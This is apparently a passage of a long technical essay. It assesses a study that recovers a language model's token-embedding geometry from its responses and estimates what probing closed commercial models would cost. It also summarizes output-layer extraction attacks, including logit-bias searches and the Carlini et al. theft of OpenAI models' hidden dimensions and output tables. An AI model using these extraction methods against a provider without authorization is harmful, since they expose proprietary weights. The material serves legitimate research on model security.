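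The preprint of *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* attributed the bias and the extra spread largely to sampling error. The journal version states that Option 3 has no sampling error but still reports biases for all three Options, so something else must contribute to the bias. It also attributes every difference between Options 2 and 3 to sampling error. This is a mistake, because one Option measures a single position and the other aggregates 30, so they would give different coordinates even if the model always produced the same text.

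They looked more closely at one token, the version of "}" that starts a word, by plotting the neighbour counts around it. The curve from the original table rises vertically at a radius of about 1.2, then continues with a shallower slope. They interpret the vertical part as the fiber, a high-dimensional sphere around the token, and the rest as the base. The curve from the recovered coordinates has only one clear slope, which appears to match the base.

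They found the same pattern across the vocabulary. Most tokens have two dimensions in the original table and one in the recovered coordinates, and a histogram of the recovered dimensions matches the base dimensions. They think this supports their view that the fiber is mostly noise and has little effect on the responses.

A hub of about a hundred short rows, like those Quemy found in other models, would be another explanation for the missing fiber. The vertical part of each token's curve would then appear at a distance roughly equal to the length of that token's row, and would shift from token to token. Robinson, Dey and Kushner report that the radius of the inner sphere varies substantially. Comparing that radius with the length of each token's row would be an easy test.

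If this explanation is right, the fiber is not a set of directions, and the recovery loses little by leaving it out. The hundred tokens could still be close together in the recovered coordinates without being any token's nearest neighbours. If they enter the count after 5,000 other tokens, they raise it by only 2 percent, which would not be visible on the plot.

The match between the histograms is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2024 estimates by Robinson and colleagues, the middle half of Llemma-7B's non-numeric tokens had dimensions between 9.44 and 11.2. A method that returned 10.5 for every token would be off by at most 1.1 for half of them. A histogram also doesn't show which token has which dimension, so randomly reassigning the recovered vectors to different tokens would leave it unchanged.

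The recovered dimension is near 10. By a rough calculation, 90 coordinates of independent, normally distributed noise would instead give a slope of around 30 between the 100th and the 3,200th neighbour. The responses do have some low-dimensional structure, but the histogram does not show that it is the structure of the hidden table.

### Tokens with unusually low dimension

A plot of each token's recovered dimension against its original one gives better evidence. A few tokens have an original dimension below 1, and Robinson, Dey and Kushner call them isolated because they have very few neighbours. Their recovered dimensions are significantly lower than those of other tokens, but closer to the overall median of about 10 than their original dimensions were. Robinson et al. consider this shift a likely effect of random sampling.

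How much this result proves depends on what a dimension below 1 means here. With a slope below 1, the radius has to grow more than tenfold to take in ten times as many tokens. If the count starts at the 100th neighbour, as in the 2024 study, this suggests a token with about a hundred very close neighbours and a wide gap around them. For example, if the 100th neighbour is at distance 0.01 and the 10,000th is at distance 1, the slope between them is log(100) / log(100), or 1.

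Llemma-7B may well contain such a group. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues noticed a very small region of low-dimension tokens that all appeared to be non-printing Unicode characters. Roughly nine-tenths of the 100 tokens in the low-dimension sample must be non-numeric, because there are only 44 numeric tokens and, by the published quartiles, only about a quarter of them have a dimension below 5.

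If most of the low-dimension tokens have nearly identical rows, recovering their low dimension is much easier than recovering the shape of the vocabulary. Any continuous model gives nearly the same response to nearly identical rows, so these tokens would stay together even without Theorem 1. The recovered coordinates would correctly show a tight clump, but that would reveal little about the other 31,000 or more tokens.

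The same example could explain the pull towards 10. Suppose the recovery stretches distances within the group ten times more than distances outside it. With the 10,000th neighbour still at distance 1, the 100th is then at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the slope rises from 1 to 2. A factor of 50 instead of ten raises the slope to 6.6, and a factor of 63 raises it to 10. An embedding can stretch some regions more than others, so this bias could occur even if the probabilities were measured perfectly.

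### The curvature does not match

Robinson, Dey and Kushner also used the recovered coordinates to estimate the Ricci scalar curvature at each token, and compared the estimates with the 2024 values for the original table.

| Source of the coordinates | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding table | −185 | −169 | −153 |
| Recovered from responses | −1,403 | −661 | −165 |

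The paper explains that the method recovers topology, whereas curvature depends on distances, which can change dramatically. This is correct, so the mismatch in curvature doesn't count against the theorem. But it doesn't support the theorem either, since a failed recovery would also give the wrong curvature.

A change of scale alone cannot explain the difference, because it would multiply every curvature by the same number. That number would have to be 3.9 to turn the median of −169 into −661, and the quartiles would then be about −724 and −598. The actual quartiles are much further apart. Curvature estimates are quite noisy, but noise aside, this suggests that the recovery stretches different parts of the token subspace by very different amounts. It is also consistent with the stretching that could pull low dimensions towards 10.

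Both sets of values are mostly negative, but agreement in sign is weak evidence, because many clouds of points could give negative estimates.

### What the experiment left untested

Robinson, Dey and Kushner claim recovery up to homeomorphism but test only dimension. Matching dimensions are necessary for a homeomorphism but far from sufficient. For example, the surface of a ball and the surface of a doughnut both have dimension two, but neither can be bent or stretched into the other. They acknowledge this limitation and consider a full check infeasible, even theoretically.

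A more demanding test would use persistent homology, a method for finding the pieces, loops and cavities in a cloud of points. The researcher places a ball around every point, increases the radius, and records the radii at which each feature appears and disappears. As the balls overlap, separate pieces merge, and loops form and later fill in. Points sampled from a circle, for instance, start as many pieces, join into a ring, and remain a ring until the balls cover the middle. Features that persist over a wide range of radii probably belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones usually arise by chance from the sampling.

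Robinson, Dey and Kushner tried to compare the original and recovered token subspaces in this way but ran out of memory, which they attribute to Llemma-7B's high fiber dimensions. The number of tokens is also a serious obstacle, because the standard construction may have to consider every group of three points to detect when loops fill in, and 32,016 tokens form about 5.5 trillion such groups.

The comparison could be done with less computation. A sample of 1,000 tokens has only 166 million groups of three, and a researcher could repeat the comparison on many samples. Finding the separate pieces requires only the distances between pairs of tokens, which the dimension estimates already use. Since an embedding can change the radii at which features appear, the comparison should focus on which features persist rather than on the exact radii.

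An open model also allows a test with a known answer. The transformer accepts any vector of 4096 numbers, including vectors that are not token embeddings. A researcher could feed it 1,000 points from a circle in the latent space, run Algorithm 1 on them, and check whether the recovered coordinates form a single loop. Repeating this with a sphere, or with a disc joined to a loop, would test the claim about topology directly, without requiring the researcher to know what shape the real tokens lie on.

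The experiment did not estimate probabilities from sampled text, which the researchers expected to take much longer and introduce substantially more error. It also covered only one model, and they acknowledge that many more are needed. No replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Controls that would sharpen the result

The existing data would support several more informative comparisons, the simplest being a token-by-token correlation between the original and recovered dimensions. The article plots the two against each other but gives no coefficient. A single coefficient for the whole vocabulary would not be enough, because a small group of extreme tokens can produce a correlation on its own. Suppose every low-dimension token in the sample of 200 had a recovered dimension of 6 and every other token had 10. The correlation could be high even though the recovered dimensions would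 not reflect any differences within either group. It would be better to calculate the correlation separately for tokens with dimensions between, say, 8 and 14.

Neighbour overlap would test the arrangement of the tokens more directly. It is the number of a token's ten nearest neighbours in the original table that are also among its ten nearest in the recovered coordinates, averaged over all tokens. Two random lists of ten would share 0.003 tokens on average, so an average overlap of even one would be about 300 times the chance level. A high overlap would be strong evidence that the coordinates reflect the hidden table, but a low one would not refute the theorem, since an embedding can reorder neighbours.

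Shuffling each of the 90 coordinates separately among the tokens would show how much of the result depends on recovering the embedding geometry. This would keep each coordinate's distribution but remove its relationship to the others. If the dimension estimates still came out near 10, their agreement with the base dimension would be a coincidence.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses such controls in a related setting. It measures how the loops in a model's internal vectors change during training and finds most of the change in the first third. When the order of the saved versions of the model is shuffled, the change spreads out almost evenly, so the early concentration depends on the true order. It also computes simpler statistics on the same vectors, such as the mean distance between pairs. These soon return to their baseline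 while the topological measure stays elevated, so it adds information that they don't provide. A similar control for Llemma-7B might be to predict a token's dimension only from whether it is a printable character.

The most revealing control would be to compare the coordinates recovered from Llemma-7B with both its own embedding table and that of Mistral-7B, which has the same vocabulary. If the coordinates matched both tables equally well, they would reflect features that the two models share, such as English grammar or the way the vocabulary was built, rather than Llemma-7B's particular table.

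Robinson and colleagues found the same set of non-printing characters, with the same geometric features, in Mistral-7B as in Llemma-7B. Someone who had never queried Llemma-7B could therefore probably have guessed many of its low-dimension tokens from Mistral-7B's table. The typical dimension would be harder to guess, because the 2024 median for Llemma-7B was almost twice that for Mistral-7B.

### Does topology affect behaviour?

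Robinson, Dey and Kushner argue more broadly that, since they can recover the token subspace from a model's responses, its topology must have a "direct and measurable impact" on the model's behaviour. They suggest this may explain why language models perform poorly on certain queries.

The recovery doesn't establish the claim about the embedding table's topology, which is stronger than the obvious point that the table affects behaviour. As in the earlier example of a distorted latent space, we could move the rows of Llemma-7B's table, this time to distinct points on a smooth curve, and place a smooth function in front of the transformer that returns each row to its original position. Such a function exists for any finite set of distinct points. The altered model would give the same responses, but its token subspace would have dimension one.

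Algorithm 1 would recover the same coordinates from both models, with a dimension of about 10. That would be right for the original but wrong for the altered model, whose added function has to bend and stretch the curve enormously. A successful recovery therefore supports the claim that Llemma-7B's transformer preserves much of the table's arrangement on the way to the output. This finding is interesting if it holds under the controls above, but it does not isolate an effect of topology.

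To test whether the topology of the embeddings affects the responses, a researcher would have to change the embedding table while leaving the transformer alone. One change could stretch a region without altering its topology, and another could merge two separate groups of tokens, with the rows moving equally far on average in both. If merging the groups consistently affected the responses more than stretching the region, topology would be a plausible reason, but the researcher would still need to rule out other differences between the changes, such as the directions in which the rows moved.

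### Odd responses and glitch tokens

The responses Algorithm 1 collects are sometimes curious. After the token for unknown text, Llemma-7B produced a count of page views followed by a statement about Turing machines. After a token for a single byte, it produced a time and date from September 2008, in the style of a Wikipedia discussion page. After "}", it produced only spaces.

The last response may be a problem for Option 1. If the model is nearly certain of each space, most of the 90 coordinates are close to 1 or 0, and any other token that leads to a long, predictable repetition will have similar coordinates. The "}" in the plot of neighbour counts may be a different token from this one, since vocabularies often have separate versions for the start and the middle of a word, but the problem would apply to any repetitive response.

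Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest that their prompts may be finding glitch tokens, which trigger erratic output. A common explanation is that these tokens were so rare in the training text that the model never learned useful vectors for them. Non-printing characters with nearly identical rows would fit that explanation well.

The published examples are much less convincing. A model given only a start token and one fragment has almost no context, so producing a plausible opening of some document is normal behaviour. The article includes only five responses, chosen because they were intriguing, and no responses to ordinary words for comparison. A proper test would be to place the suspected tokens in normal sentences and check whether the model handles them worse than similar tokens.

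The suggestion resembles the prediction by Robinson and colleagues that prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable responses than equivalent prompts without them. In their conference poster, they write more cautiously that irregular tokens "may explain" glitch tokens. But none of the five tokens with odd responses is among the 33 irregular tokens they list for Llemma-7B, which include many ordinary words, such as "though", "kind" and "victory". The five examples therefore provide no evidence of a connection, though they are too few to rule one out.

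They also predict highly variable output when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, but there is no clear reason to expect this. An identical prompt gives the transformer identical vectors every time, so the neighbourhood of those vectors does not affect the variation between repeats. That variation comes from the random sampling of tokens and depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

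The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025 still includes the prediction about equivalent prompts, and no later test of it seems to have appeared. The Llemma-7B experiment already produced the data for a first test, namely the distances between tokens in both the original table and the responses. Robinson, Dey and Kushner could use these distances to check whether responses change more steeply around the 33 irregular tokens than around similar regular ones.

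## What a closed model would require

A researcher cannot read a closed model's probabilities from the transformer, as was possible in the Llemma-7B test. The provider's interface returns either a short list of log-probabilities or only text. At 2026 prices, collecting enough log-probabilities for a large vocabulary could cost about $20, while estimating the same probabilities from text could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

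### What the interfaces return in 2026

The interface described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of the response, and the newer one described in *Create a model response* can also include them. However, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, log-probabilities are available only when the reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without first writing hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, does not have that setting, so it cannot return log-probabilities.

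Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. About a year later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that log-probabilities still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models. A reply said that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one agrees with a Vertex AI error message that a user posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*.

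| Models | Log-probabilities per position |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | up to 20, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | available |
| Gemini 3.X | none |

### Working with twenty log-probabilities

If the closed model resembles Llemma-7B, with d = 29, the theorem requires more than 58 numbers per token, so three positions with 20 numbers each are enough. To avoid random sampling between positions, the researcher can send three prompts for each token, with zero, one and two fixed tokens after it, and read only the first position of each response. A 200,000-token vocabulary then takes 600,000 requests. If the prompts average 11 tokens and each response is one token long, that is 6.6 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the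 total is about $19.

The researcher doesn't know d for a closed model, so 60 numbers may be too few. They can add more prompts and check whether the recovered dimension stops changing.

The 20 listed tokens also differ from prompt to prompt, so only their sorted probabilities give consistent coordinates. To record the same tokens every time, a researcher could use logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to one token's raw score. Nazir and Finlayson describe how to search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. If the top token has probability 0.4 and the target needs a bias of 3.69 to overtake it, the target's probability is 0.4 × e^(−3.69), or 0.01. (Their formula adds the bias to the log-probability instead of subtracting it, apparently a slip.)

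A binary search takes about 11 requests to find a bias between 0 and 20 to within 0.01, which gives the probability to within 1 percent. Reaching that precision by counting how often a token appears would take 990,000 responses for a token with probability 0.01. For 59 fixed tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000, the search takes about 130 million requests, or roughly $3,900 on GPT-6 Sol. The search works only if the model accepts logit bias and always outputs its top token, and OpenAI warns that support for such settings varies by model.

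### Sending one token at a time

Interfaces usually accept text, which the provider's tokenizer splits into tokens. If the provider publishes the tokenizer, the researcher has the full vocabulary. Otherwise, the researcher can collect tokens from the log-probability lists, since OpenAI's interfaces return each candidate token with its probability. Logit bias might reveal the whole vocabulary. According to the documentation, a bias of 100 should make the model select only the chosen token, so a researcher could go through the token index numbers one by one and read the resulting text. The interface also reports the number of tokens in each prompt, so a researcher can tell whether a string is one token or several by comparing its count with that of a known single token.

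Some tokens cannot be sent alone. A text interface accepts only whole characters, but Llemma-7B has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, and many of these are only part of a character. For example, the byte 0xC5 is the first half of "ő". Other tokens merge with the text around them or lose a leading space. Fixed separators such as line breaks can prevent some of this, and the researcher can check whether they worked from the prompt's token count. The researcher must omit any token that still cannot be sent. Omitting 256 of 32,016 tokens would hardly affect the typical dimension, but it could remove some of the unusual tokens that make the geometry interesting.

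Providers may also add a hidden system prompt and a chat template that marks where the user's text begins and ends. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* argues that these do not interfere with the method, because a fresh conversation will usually start with the same hidden text and the theorem allows any fixed prefix. The template normally adds tokens after the user's text too, which the extension to longer prompts should cover. The hidden text has to stay the same across all queries, so a system prompt that includes the date would be a problem if the queries ran past midnight.

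Even constant hidden text can make tokens hard to distinguish in practice. A chat model that receives only "ot" will probably ask what the user meant, and it may answer thousands of other fragments the same way. If 98 percent of the responses begin identically, only the remaining 2 percent can distinguish the tokens. The topology could still be intact, but measurement error would easily hide such small differences. A fixed instruction that makes the response depend on the token, such as a request to continue the text, should work better.

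Longer responses may help as well. Nazir and Finlayson trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the output probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. It recovered 24 percent of the prompts exactly from one position, and a version trained on 32 positions recovered 51 percent when given 64. Later positions therefore contain information about the prompt that is hard to get from the first one.

### Reasoning and truncated sampling

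When a model reasons before it answers, the first visible token depends on the random choices in the hidden reasoning. The average over many runs should still vary smoothly with the prompt token, but each run costs more. Turning reasoning off would solve this, but GPT-6 Astra does not allow it.

Suppose a researcher collects 50 responses from Astra for each of 200,000 tokens, and each response contains 20 tokens of text plus 100 tokens of reasoning. The output would total 1.2 billion tokens, five-sixths of it reasoning that the researcher doesn't want. At $50 per million tokens, this output would cost $60,000, and ten-token prompts would add $1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50 percent discount for requests sent in batches, which would reduce the total to $30,500.

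Truncated sampling causes a different problem because it can make the output probabilities jump, which the theorem doesn't allow. With top_p set to 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, discards the rest and rescales. Suppose the probabilities are 0.600, 0.349, 0.030 and 0.021. The first two add up to 0.949, so the software also keeps the third, with a rescaled probability of 0.031. If a tiny movement of the prompt token raises the second probability to 0.351 and lowers the fourth to 0.019, the first two add up to 0.951 and the third token's probability drops to zero.

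Truncation by top_p can make token probabilities jump. Researchers can avoid this by setting top_p to 1 where the interface permits it. Moonshot's model service, Kimi, fixes top_p at 0.95 in at least one configuration. There, the best option is to record only the most likely tokens, because truncation at 0.95 raises their probabilities by at most about 5 percent, which keeps the jumps small. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen, is less of a concern even at an unusual value. It changes the probabilities smoothly as long as it stays constant and above zero.

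### A model that changes during the run

Identical requests may not return identical probabilities, even with all settings fixed. OpenAI has deprecated both the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and the fingerprint that identified the server configuration. Even with them, it never guaranteed identical results. A researcher can send a few hundred control tokens repeatedly throughout the run and treat the variation in their coordinates as measurement error.

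The same control tokens can reveal a change of model, which the model's name may not show because some names are aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that "gpt-5.6" leads to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and the company could later point such a name to another model. Requesting a dated version is safer, although even those disappear eventually. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several models. Features can disappear too. The Vertex AI user received log-probabilities from two Gemini models until the day the error appeared.

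A short run reduces these risks. At 100 requests per second, ten million responses take 28 hours and 200 million take 23 days. Sending the tokens in random order also helps. Otherwise, a change halfway through the run could separate the first half of the vocabulary from the second and look like a feature of the token subspace.

### The cost of counting text

When an interface returns only text, the standard error of a probability p counted from r responses is

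√(p(1 − p)/r).

For p = 0.01 and r = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.003, or about a third of p. Reducing it to a tenth of p requires r = 9,900.

At later positions, counting has the advantage of estimating the smooth averaged probabilities instead of those along a single response.

Repeating the Llemma-7B run with r = 1,000 would take about 960 million response tokens. The same laptop would need 13,000 hours, or about a year and a half.

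For a commercial model with a 200,000-token vocabulary, m = 20 and r = 50 require 200 million response tokens. These would cost $2,000 at GPT-6 Sol's rates, used here as an example of what access to a text-only model might cost. Newer OpenAI models do not return several responses to one request, so the researcher pays for the prompt each time, which adds $200 if prompts are ten tokens long. Many research groups can afford the total of $2,200, but it grows in proportion to r and reaches $44,000 at r = 1,000.

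### How noise changes the geometry

Sampling error pushes tokens apart. If the true distance between two tokens is s, the squared distance between their estimated coordinates is on average

s² + ν²,

where ν² is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates of both tokens. Even two tokens with identical rows would appear to be about ν apart.

Suppose the researcher estimates three probabilities at each of 20 positions, with true values near 0.40, 0.15 and 0.08. The variances of the estimates add up to 0.44/r per position, so ν² is 2 × 20 × 0.44/r, or about 17.6/r. At r = 50, ν is 0.59. If each of the 60 true probabilities differs by 0.05 between two tokens, the true distance is 0.39, which is smaller than ν.

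This error inflates the estimated dimension. If the true number of neighbours grows as sⁿ, the slope measured against the observed distance is roughly

n(1 + ν²/s²).

Because ν contributes to every observed distance, including the smallest, the observed distances span a narrower range than the true ones. The count therefore rises more steeply over that range. When ν equals s, the apparent dimension is twice the true one.

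The next table applies the formula to tokens with a true dimension of 10 at a true distance of 0.39. The costs are for 200,000 tokens at GPT-6 Sol's rates, with ten-token prompts and m = 20.

| Responses per token (r) | Standard error for p = 0.01 | ν | Apparent dimension | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.94 | mostly noise | $880 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.59 | mostly noise | $2,200 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.30 | 16 | $8,800 |
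| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 11 | $44,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 10 | $440,000 |

The formula ignores random variation in the noise and stops being useful once ν exceeds s. The estimate then approaches the value for pure noise, which is roughly 25 for 60 independent, normally distributed coordinates. The results also depend heavily on the assumed distance. If two tokens' probabilities differ by 0.01 instead of 0.05, the researcher needs 25 times as many responses for the same accuracy.

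Noise can also make tokens differ in ways unrelated to the embedding table. A probability of 0.97 has about an eighth of the variance of a probability of 0.40. Tokens with very predictable continuations therefore have less noise in their coordinates, and their dimensions may look lower for that reason alone.

Sorting the estimated probabilities adds another bias. If two tokens each have a true probability of 0.5, one will usually appear more often by chance, so the larger estimate averages 0.588 with 20 responses, 0.556 with 50 and 0.513 with 1,000.

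The bias is much worse when many tokens are equally likely. If 1,000 tokens each have probability 0.001, then 20 responses will start with 20 different tokens 83 percent of the time. The three largest estimates are then all 0.05, which is fifty times too high. Sampling from 10,000 equally likely tokens would usually give the same result, so prompts with very different responses could receive the same coordinates.

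A researcher can avoid the sorting bias by randomly dividing the vocabulary into 60 fixed groups and counting how often the response begins with a token from each group. The 60 frequencies add up to one, so they supply 59 independent numbers, just enough for d = 29. Each response needs only one token, which reduces the cost at r = 1,000 from $44,000 to $6,000. But each group mixes thousands of tokens, so the true distances may shrink as well.

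With such unsorted coordinates, the researcher can also remove the inflation of distances on average. The researcher splits each token's responses into halves A and B. For tokens x and y, the products of matching coordinates in (x_A − y_A) and (x_B − y_B) add up, on average, to the true squared distance, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Individual estimates remain noisy, and some estimated squared distances are even negative, so this reduces but does not eliminate the need for more responses.

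### Are a few tens of responses enough?

Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest starting with r in the tens, because deployed models often choose from only a few tens of the most likely tokens. But they warn that r may have to be a fairly large fraction of the vocabulary if many unlikely tokens matter.

The suggested number of responses seems too low even when truncation leaves only 20 candidates. If all 20 are equally likely, each has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in 20 responses, so about seven will be missing. Seeing every candidate at least once takes 72 responses on average, and measuring their probabilities takes far more. In the table above, noise still dominates at r = 50.

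A few dozen responses might be enough to separate tokens that produce entirely different text, but they are probably too few for a dimension estimate, which depends on small differences between neighbouring tokens. In the example, a useful estimate needs closer to 1,000 responses.

Following the warning instead would be very expensive. If r is a tenth of a 200,000-token vocabulary, each token needs 20,000 responses. With m = 20, that comes to 80 billion response tokens, or $800,000 at GPT-6 Sol's output rate. Because r then grows with the vocabulary, doubling the vocabulary would quadruple the cost. Robinson, Dey and Kushner sensibly recommend models with small vocabularies when probabilities have to be estimated.

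### A pilot on an open model

Before paying for responses from a closed model, a researcher can find out how many are enough by running a pilot on an open model. The researcher estimates the open model's probabilities from its text, as if it were closed, and compares the recovered dimensions with the known ones. Llemma-7B is a good choice because the results for exact probabilities already exist.

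The first stage needs only the first position of each response. The researcher runs all 32,016 prompts once, which would take about 26 minutes at the speed of the published run, and saves the full list of probabilities for each prompt. The researcher can then draw 20, 50, 1,000 or 100,000 tokens from each list without running the model again, which is equivalent to sampling that many one-token responses.

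For each r, the researcher estimates the dimensions from the sampled coordinates. Comparing these estimates with the dimensions from the exact probabilities shows how much error sampling adds. Comparing them with the dimensions from the embedding table, measured at the larger radii, shows how well the whole method works. If even the exact probabilities give the wrong dimension for a token, collecting more responses won't correct it.

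The second stage adds the restrictions of a real interface one at a time, such as a top_p of 0.95 or a limit of 20 log-probabilities. It should also include an open chat model with its template, because Llemma-7B is not a chat model and may give more varied responses to single tokens than a chat model would. Longer responses require real text at this stage. For Llemma-7B's vocabulary, setting m = 20 and r = 50 gives 32 million tokens, which would take about 18 days at the speed of the published run. A data-centre processor that handles many prompts at once would be much faster.

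The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success. A matching median alone is too weak a test, because noise could raise an underestimate to the right value by accident. A better criterion would also include the controls suggested above for the Llemma-7B test, namely correlation, neighbour overlap and shuffled coordinates.

The smallest r that passes in the pilot gives a first estimate of the budget for the closed model. With 200,000 tokens and m = 20 at GPT-6 Sol's rates, each additional response per token costs $44. If the pilot passes only at r = 10,000, querying a text-only model at those rates would cost $440,000, and a model that returns log-probabilities would be a better subject.

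## Other ways to infer the geometry from outside

Algorithm 1 varies one input token and records the model's responses. An outsider can also decompose the model's output layer, substitute an open model's embedding table, or ask the model which words are alike.

### The output layer

As noted earlier, a model computes its logits z by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed matrix. The vector is the hidden state h, with D numbers, where D usually equals the dimension of the latent space. The matrix is the output table W, with one row of D numbers for each token:

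z = W h.

The vector z is a weighted sum of the D columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. For every prompt, z therefore lies in the subspace those columns span, which has at most D dimensions.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to extract the output tables of commercial models. They put the logit vectors from n random prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Each column of Q is W times a hidden state, so Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. A singular value decomposition then rewrites the matrix as

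Q = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and so are those of V. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how widely the responses spread in each independent direction. With more than D prompts, only D singular values should differ from zero. Rounding errors make the others tiny instead of exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest drop between consecutive values. In Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2048, it comes after 2047 values.

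This number can be much larger than the dimension of the shape that the tokens lie on. A coiled wire, for example, is one-dimensional but spans three dimensions. Similarly, the rows of an embedding table can lie on a 10-dimensional shape and still span all 4096 dimensions.

### Five tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2). An outsider sees only the three columns of logits.

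| Token | True row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | (3.67, 0.71) |
| dog | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (3.67, −0.71) |
| sat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1.22, 0.71) |
| while | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1.22, −0.71) |
| the | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | (0, −1.41) |

The third column of logits is the sum of the first two, so it adds no new direction. The singular values are 5.48, 2 and 0, which gives the correct hidden dimension of two. Multiplying the first two columns of U by their singular values gives the recovered rows.

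The recovered table is WG, where G is an invertible matrix with rows (1.22, 0.71) and (2.45, 0). More prompts would not reveal G, because a model with the table WG and hidden states G⁻¹h gives exactly the same logits:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh.

Because of this ambiguity, the recovered table may not preserve distances. In the true table, the nearest token to "cat" is "sat", at distance 1, while "dog" is 2.24 away. In the recovered table, "dog" is nearest at 1.41 and "sat" is 2.45 away. The recovered table does preserve straight lines and parallel differences. For example, the step from "dog" to "cat" equals the step from "while" to "sat" in each table.

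This is still a much smaller ambiguity than the homeomorphism that remains after Algorithm 1. The logits are the hidden state multiplied by a matrix, so any distortion between them has to be linear.

### What the attack recovered in 2024

Commercial interfaces did not return raw logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let the user add a bias to any token's logit. A large bias brings a chosen token into the list. Suppose a bias of 20 gives "dog" a log-probability near 0 and leaves "sat" at −17. Without the bias, the logit of "sat" would be 20 − 17 = 3 higher than the logit of "dog". Carlini and colleagues biased four tokens at a time and compared them with a fifth, which gave them four logit differences per query.

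These differences determine the logits only up to a constant for each prompt. The recovered rows may therefore all be off by the same vector, which shifts the token embeddings without changing the shape they form.

They first tested the method on six open models. It found the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 directions. After they chose the best G by comparing the results with the true weights, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized table.

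They then tried five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output table | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
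| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, forbidding logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since their attack is about ten times cheaper with both. They also showed that logit bias alone is enough in principle. They recovered logits by searching for the biases at which the chosen token changes, which took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query using log-probabilities.

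### Research since the attack

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that access to token probabilities has become increasingly rare. They studied what an outsider could learn from an interface that ranks tokens by probability but hides the probabilities. Each ranking provides many inequalities. For example, if "sat" ranks above "dog", the row for "sat" multiplied by h is larger than the row for "dog" multiplied by h.

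In experiments on open models, full rankings were enough to recover the output table approximately. A provider can prevent this by returning only a short enough list of top tokens, and the 20 that OpenAI's interfaces return are presumably few enough.

Finding a table that fits the rankings exactly is computationally intractable in general. The rankings are also very sensitive to the weights. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, the new output table could not produce any of the old model's full rankings that the researchers tested. Both problems matter more for identifying a model from its outputs than for studying its geometry, where an approximate table would usually be enough.

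*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity in G. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the output layer, so the rescaled states lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid. An outsider who fits the ellipsoid to enough responses learns how much the layer stretches each direction. G can then only be a rotation or reflection, neither of which changes distances.

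Even then, the distances would not exactly match those of W, because the model also multiplies each coordinate of the rescaled state by a learned weight. The ellipsoid shows only the combined effect of these weights and W.

The paper demonstrates the fit on a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension D of 64, where the recovered values closely match the true ones. The number of queries grows as D³ log D and the computing time as D⁶, so going from D = 64 to D = 4096 takes roughly half a million times as many queries and 69 billion times as much computation. For a model of practical size, the embeddings can therefore still be recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map.

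### Models with one table and models with two

How much we can learn about the input embedding from the output table depends on whether they are the same table. Some developers use one table for both, which is called tying the embeddings, while others train two separate tables. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, by Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), covers models of both kinds. GPT-2, Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama 3 models have tied tables, while the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 have separate ones.

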